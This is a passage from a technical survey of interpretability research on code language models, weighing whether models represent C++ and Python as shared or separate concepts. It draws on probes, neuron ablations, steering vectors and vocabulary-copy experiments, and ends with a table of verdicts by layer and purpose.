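Kargaran and colleagues then measured how often a snippet was closer to its own translation than to any other snippet. With 581 snippets, chance would give about 0.1%. The average was around 90% in the second-to-last layer. Python matched the other languages less well than the rest did. But shared variable names and comments could account for many of the matches.

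Diera and colleagues ran a harder version with 100 contest problems whose solutions were not written as translations of each other. They mapped solutions in two languages into the space of a third, then used each solution in one language to search for the solution to the same problem in the other. They scored each search as 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so second place scores 0.5. The average was about 0.2, compared with 0.05 for a random order. The model still matched problems across languages, but far less reliably than in the easier test. Shared names are probably not the only reason for the drop, because the two tests use different measures and two solutions to one problem may use different algorithms.

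Yin and colleagues proposed that layers 8 to 15 of Llama 3.1 8B are *concept layers*, which represent what code does mostly independently of the programming language. Programs that solved the same problem in different languages had their highest cosine similarity in these layers. A probe for grammatical categories also did worst at about layer 9. But the similarity measurements used raw cosines, which can be high for any two programs.

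Two other results don't have this weakness. When Yin and colleagues used the representations to identify pairs of programs that do the same thing, Llama did best at layer 9, with an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.68 when asked directly. High similarity between all programs can't explain that score, because the test also includes pairs that do different things. Diera and colleagues also found that pairs of solutions to the same problem stood out most from mismatched pairs in the middle and later layers, where their probes could still identify the language. So the middle layers represent both what a program does and which language it is in.

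### Neurons for one language or several

Kargaran and colleagues also looked for neurons that were active mainly on one or two languages. They selected 400 for each of 11 programming languages and for English, set each group to zero in turn, and measured the change in *perplexity*, which is higher when the model predicts text less well. These are the increases for four languages in Llama 3.1 8B:

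| Neurons removed | C | C++ | Python | Ruby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| C++ | 0.32 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Python | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Ruby | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.27 | 0.46 |

C and C++ affect each other, as do Python and Ruby, but the two pairs have almost no effect on each other. The "C++ neurons" did more damage to C than to C++. For predicting code, then, this experiment supports a boundary between C++ and Python better than one between C++ and C.

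In CodeLlama, removing the C++ neurons found by the same method raised perplexity on C++ by only 0.01. The researchers suspect that CodeLlama's extra training on code made its neurons more widely shared. Yin and colleagues also found that neurons chosen by this method had little effect on whether Llama could solve C++ problems, so predicting the next token and writing a working program may depend on different neurons.

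Most of the neurons selected for a language were in layers 0 to 4, with a smaller group in layers 18 to 22. Neurons selected for only one programming language were mainly in layers 29 to 31, where the model has to produce the right syntax. This fits a model that processes syntax in the early layers, shares more of its processing across languages in the middle layers, and processes syntax again in the last ones. But the representations of the languages can still differ in the middle layers, along directions that span shared neurons.

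In Llama, Yin and colleagues' C++ neurons had mattered for C++ and not for Python. Their results for a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, are less clear-cut:

| Neurons removed | C++ problems solved | Python problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 76.8% |
| 1,931 specific to C++ | 40.2% | 68.9% |
| 1,931 at random | 73.2% | 77.4% |
| 9,400 specific to Python | 75.0% | 43.9% |
| 9,400 at random | 64.0% | 54.9% |

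Removing the C++ neurons lowered the C++ score by 33 points more than random removal did, and the Python score by 8.5 points more, so about a quarter of the effect carried over to Python. Removing the Python neurons lowered the Python score by only 11 points more than random removal did, and lowered the C++ score by less. The languages are still mostly separate on this test, though the researchers chose neurons that favoured one language.

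Other boundaries differed more between models. Removing Llama's Python neurons lowered its JavaScript score from 41% to 9%, but removing Qwen's lowered its JavaScript score only from 98% to 97%. A researcher who tested only Llama might conclude that Python and JavaScript share a mechanism in code models generally.

### Variable types in Python, Java and Go

A model can have separate neurons for the syntax of two programming languages and still share a mechanism between them for something more specific. North and colleagues looked for a shared mechanism that tracks a variable's type, such as whether `x` is a whole number or a piece of text. The abstract also mentions function scope (where in a program a name is valid), but the paper tests only types and leaves scope to future work.

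They searched for attention heads that looked mainly from a variable's name to its type in every example, in all three languages. Llama 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B each had some. The researchers then trained small neural networks as probes to read the type from the model's representation of the name. They trained each probe on one language and tested it on all three, first in the normal model and then with the heads switched off. These are the accuracies for GPT-J:

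| Probe trained on | Python | Java | Go | Python, heads off | Java, heads off | Go, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 45% | 45% |
| Java | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25% | 95% | 55% |
| Go | 100% | 95% | 100% | 40% | 60% | 85% |

The transfer in the normal model is strong evidence that it represents types in Python, Java and Go in a shared format. Transfer was just as good in Llama 2, but in Pythia a probe trained on Go correctly classified only 72% of the Java examples.

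With the heads off, the Java probe still worked on Java but not on Python or Go. North and colleagues suggest that it fell back on cues from Java's own syntax. They also conclude that switching off the heads removed the type information, but the experiment doesn't establish this. They tested the old probes without retraining them, so the information may have survived in a form the probes couldn't read. Switching off random heads for comparison would show how much of the drop came from general damage to the model.

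A C++ declaration such as `int x = 5;` looks the same in Java, so the same heads might well work for C++. If they did, C++ and Python would count as one concept for tracking types. An experiment to test this would be easy to add.

Transfer can also be partial in a way that accuracy doesn't capture. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) took the internal state for a program's strategy (how it carries out a computation) and inserted it while a model wrote in another language. Success depended heavily on both languages. When it worked, the model sometimes wrote the program differently than when asked for the same strategy in words, so the inserted state may contain both the computation and a language-specific way of writing it.

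### Separating a statement from its keyword

A neuron that is active on every Python `break` statement might respond to the idea of leaving a loop, or only to the word "break". CSP-Atlas tries to tell these two cases apart for 106 Python concepts: 43 types of syntax, such as loops and imports, and 63 built-in names, such as `print` and `list`. It uses a small eight-layer model from OpenAI in which most neurons are inactive on any given input.

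For `break`, the method works like this:

1. Write many programs that contain a `break` statement, varying the built-ins, variable names and surrounding code.
2. Keep the neurons that are active across all these variations. Call this set A.
3. Write valid programs that contain the word but no `break` statement. It might be in a comment, in a piece of text or inside a longer name such as `breakdown_count`. Call the neurons active on these set B.
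4. Remove B from A. The share of A that remains is the *concept fraction*.

If A has 10 neurons and 6 of them are also in B, the concept fraction is 40%. The subtraction also removes neurons that are active on all Python code, since they are in both sets.

At layer 5, the concept fraction averaged 30% for a group of six constructs, 9% for other constructs with keywords, such as `for` and `if`, and 3% for built-in names. With a stricter threshold for counting a neuron as active, the six constructs reached 62.5%, but that was only 10 of 16 neurons. The method can't test types of syntax that have no keyword of their own, such as addition.

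The six constructs were the two forms of `import` (`import x` and `from x import y`), `break`, `continue`, `pass` and `assert`. They do very different things. For example, `import` loads a library, `break` leaves a loop and `assert` checks a condition. Yet the model's neurons for them were similar enough to form a cluster, and Wilam points out that each is a single statement with no block of code inside it. Someone sorting Python by purpose would probably not group them this way, but the grouping partly matches Python's syntax, since the Python manual lists all six as "simple statements", along with others such as `return`.

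The cluster also depends on the settings. When Wilam cut the tree into four clusters, the six formed a single cluster at layer 3. At later layers, the same cut spread them over at least two clusters, though they were still closer to each other than to other concepts. Wilam did not remove the neurons to see whether the model used them.

The method of separating a concept from its keyword would be useful for C++ and Python. If a direction represents C++ rather than its vocabulary, activation along it should stay near zero on a Python program whose comments mention `nullptr` and `#include`.

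### Python and Rust in two models

Wilam's later study applied the method to Python and Rust in two larger models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. It covered 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts that had a keyword to test. Comparing two languages in two models can show whether a result depends on the language or the model.

Concepts with high concept fractions in one model tended to have high fractions in the other. The rank correlation was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, where 1 would mean the same order, so more than half of the variation in rank is unexplained. Part of the Python correlation may come from the built-in names, which make up 34 of the 58 concepts and had low fractions in both models. Rust's groups of concepts had similar averages, so its correlation is harder to explain by differences between groups.

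The concepts were clearest at different depths in different models. The concept fraction peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek, for both languages. A finding about C++ and Python at layer 15 of Llama is therefore a poor guide to layer 15 of another model.

To see what the languages shared, Wilam matched seven constructs and divided the number of neurons in both sets by the size of the smaller set:

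| Construct | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Loops such as `for` | 53% | 34% |
| Branches such as `if` | 52% | 27% |
| `return` | 50% | 18% |
| Type definitions | 43% | 15% |
| Loop control such as `break` | 33% | 29% |
| Imports | 25% | 13% |
| Function definitions (`def` and `fn`) | 15% | 4% |

Wilam counted any overlap above 10% as shared, so only Qwen's function definitions failed. But chance alone could exceed that fixed cut-off. If the Rust set contained 30% of a layer's neurons, about 30% of a random set of Python neurons would fall within it. DeepSeek's higher figures might partly reflect larger sets. The order of the constructs by overlap is more informative. It was fairly similar in the two models and suggests that loops in two languages can be closer to one concept than function definitions are.

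Qwen also grouped nine Rust keywords connected with types, including `Copy`, `Eq` and `Debug`, at layer 14. Their average overlap was 0.535, against 0.112 for random groups (p < 0.001). However, according to Wilam, the clustering itself suggested the groups, so testing them on the same data makes the p-value too low. The difference is large enough that it may well be real. DeepSeek showed no such cluster. Rust programmers often write several of these keywords on one line, so Qwen could have learned the group from seeing them together in the text.

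There is some evidence that these neurons matter, but only for Python in Qwen. Removing the neurons for `import`, `try`, `while` or `assert` lowered the probability of the right token by about 3% to 5% more in real uses than in the control programs. This difference was larger than the one from removing random neurons. The test failed for `break`, although its set of neurons was one of the largest.

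### When a model learns the same structure twice

A C++ loop and a Python loop have the same structure in two forms, but even a large model may not learn that structure just once. Howe and Wingate tested a much simpler case in which the forms differ only in their tokens. They gave a model several copies of its 16,384-token vocabulary. If "apple" is token 5 in the first copy, it is token 16,389 in the second. Each English text used only one copy, so the copies had the same grammar and facts but no tokens in common.

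Models trained this way did worse than models trained with one copy, and adding more copies made them worse still. A model with 42 million parameters needed five times as many training steps to reach the same error with eight copies as with one. Learning each copy separately would take about eight times as many steps if the model had enough capacity, so it probably shared some of what it learned across copies. Howe and Wingate call the failure to share *compartmentalization*.

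When every copy of "apple" started training with the same vector, the model learned as quickly as with one vocabulary. So a solution that shares the structure exists, but training from an ordinary random start didn't find it.

Translations helped only in some cases. The researchers put the same text in two vocabularies one after the other, and a model with 15 million parameters soon learned to translate almost perfectly. With two copies, learning to translate didn't improve its predictions within either one. With eight copies, enough translated text did help. In a model with about a billion parameters, translations had to make up half of the data before they helped with eight copies. With two copies, adding more translations slightly increased the error.

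The penalty remained at all six model sizes tested, from 1.1 million to about a billion parameters. The researchers ran few experiments at the largest size, most of them only once, and today's leading models are far larger. In a separate experiment on English and Chinese, with models of up to 620 million parameters, ordinary joint training was only slightly better than giving the languages separate vocabularies, at least early in training.

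C++ and Python are an easier case because they share many tokens, such as `for`, `return`, digits and variable names, which training can use to connect the two languages. North and colleagues' probes are evidence that models do share representations between real programming languages. But the experiment with copied vocabularies shows that a model's ability to translate between C++ and Python would not be enough to establish that it has one concept of a loop. Howe and Wingate suggest comparing joint and separate vocabularies for programming languages too, but they did not do this.

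### Verdicts for C++ and Python

Each verdict in the table applies only to the purpose and layers in its row.

| Layers | Purpose | Kind of evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| nearly all layers of three code models | pick a compiler | probes for the language (Diera and colleagues) | two concepts |
| output of three embedding models | group languages into families | clusters of language averages (Yun and colleagues) | two concepts, with six clusters |
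| middle layers of several models | find programs that solve the same problem | similarity across languages (Kargaran, Yin, Diera and their colleagues) | one concept, on moderate evidence |
| one chosen layer in each of three models | make the model write C++ instead of Python | added vectors (Rahman and colleagues) | two concepts |
| one layer in each model, often 12 or 13 | make code more secure | similar security vectors (Wendlinger and colleagues) | one concept, on moderate evidence |
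| neurons across all layers of two models | write working programs | removal of neurons (Yin and colleagues) | two concepts, with some shared neurons |
| layers after the type-tracking heads | track the types of variables | probes tested across languages (North and colleagues) | not tested; Python, Java and Go look like one |
| all layers of two models | recognise a construct such as a loop | shared neurons (Wilam) | not tested; Python and Rust share some |
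| any layer | filter source code from prose | probe trained on Python and prose, then tested on C++ | not tested |
| any layer | remove a coding skill in every language | removal that carries over and survives retraining | not tested |
| layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B | decide whether to run a memory-leak checker | test for a gap, with Rust and C for comparison | not tested |

A single layer can represent both a program's language and the problem the program solves, so the verdicts for picking a compiler and for finding matching programs can both be right about it.

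The evidence for steering the programming language is good but has limits. Rahman and colleagues' vectors could sometimes override a prompt that asked for a different language, but stronger steering could make the code worse. They also judged the output with a language model, which did not fully check whether the code worked. The high similarity between the Python and C/C++ security vectors supports treating security as one concept across these languages, but a transfer test on working C++ programs would be stronger evidence.

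The filter is the opening example. The missing experiment is small, and it would need to compare Python with C++, which the pruning experiments did not do.

Much of the data for the memory-leak claim already exists too. The contest collection that Diera and colleagues used contains solutions in C++, Python, C and Rust, and records which passed their tests. The solutions are complete programs rather than single functions, so a researcher would need to extract the functions or rewrite the claim before using the crossed design.
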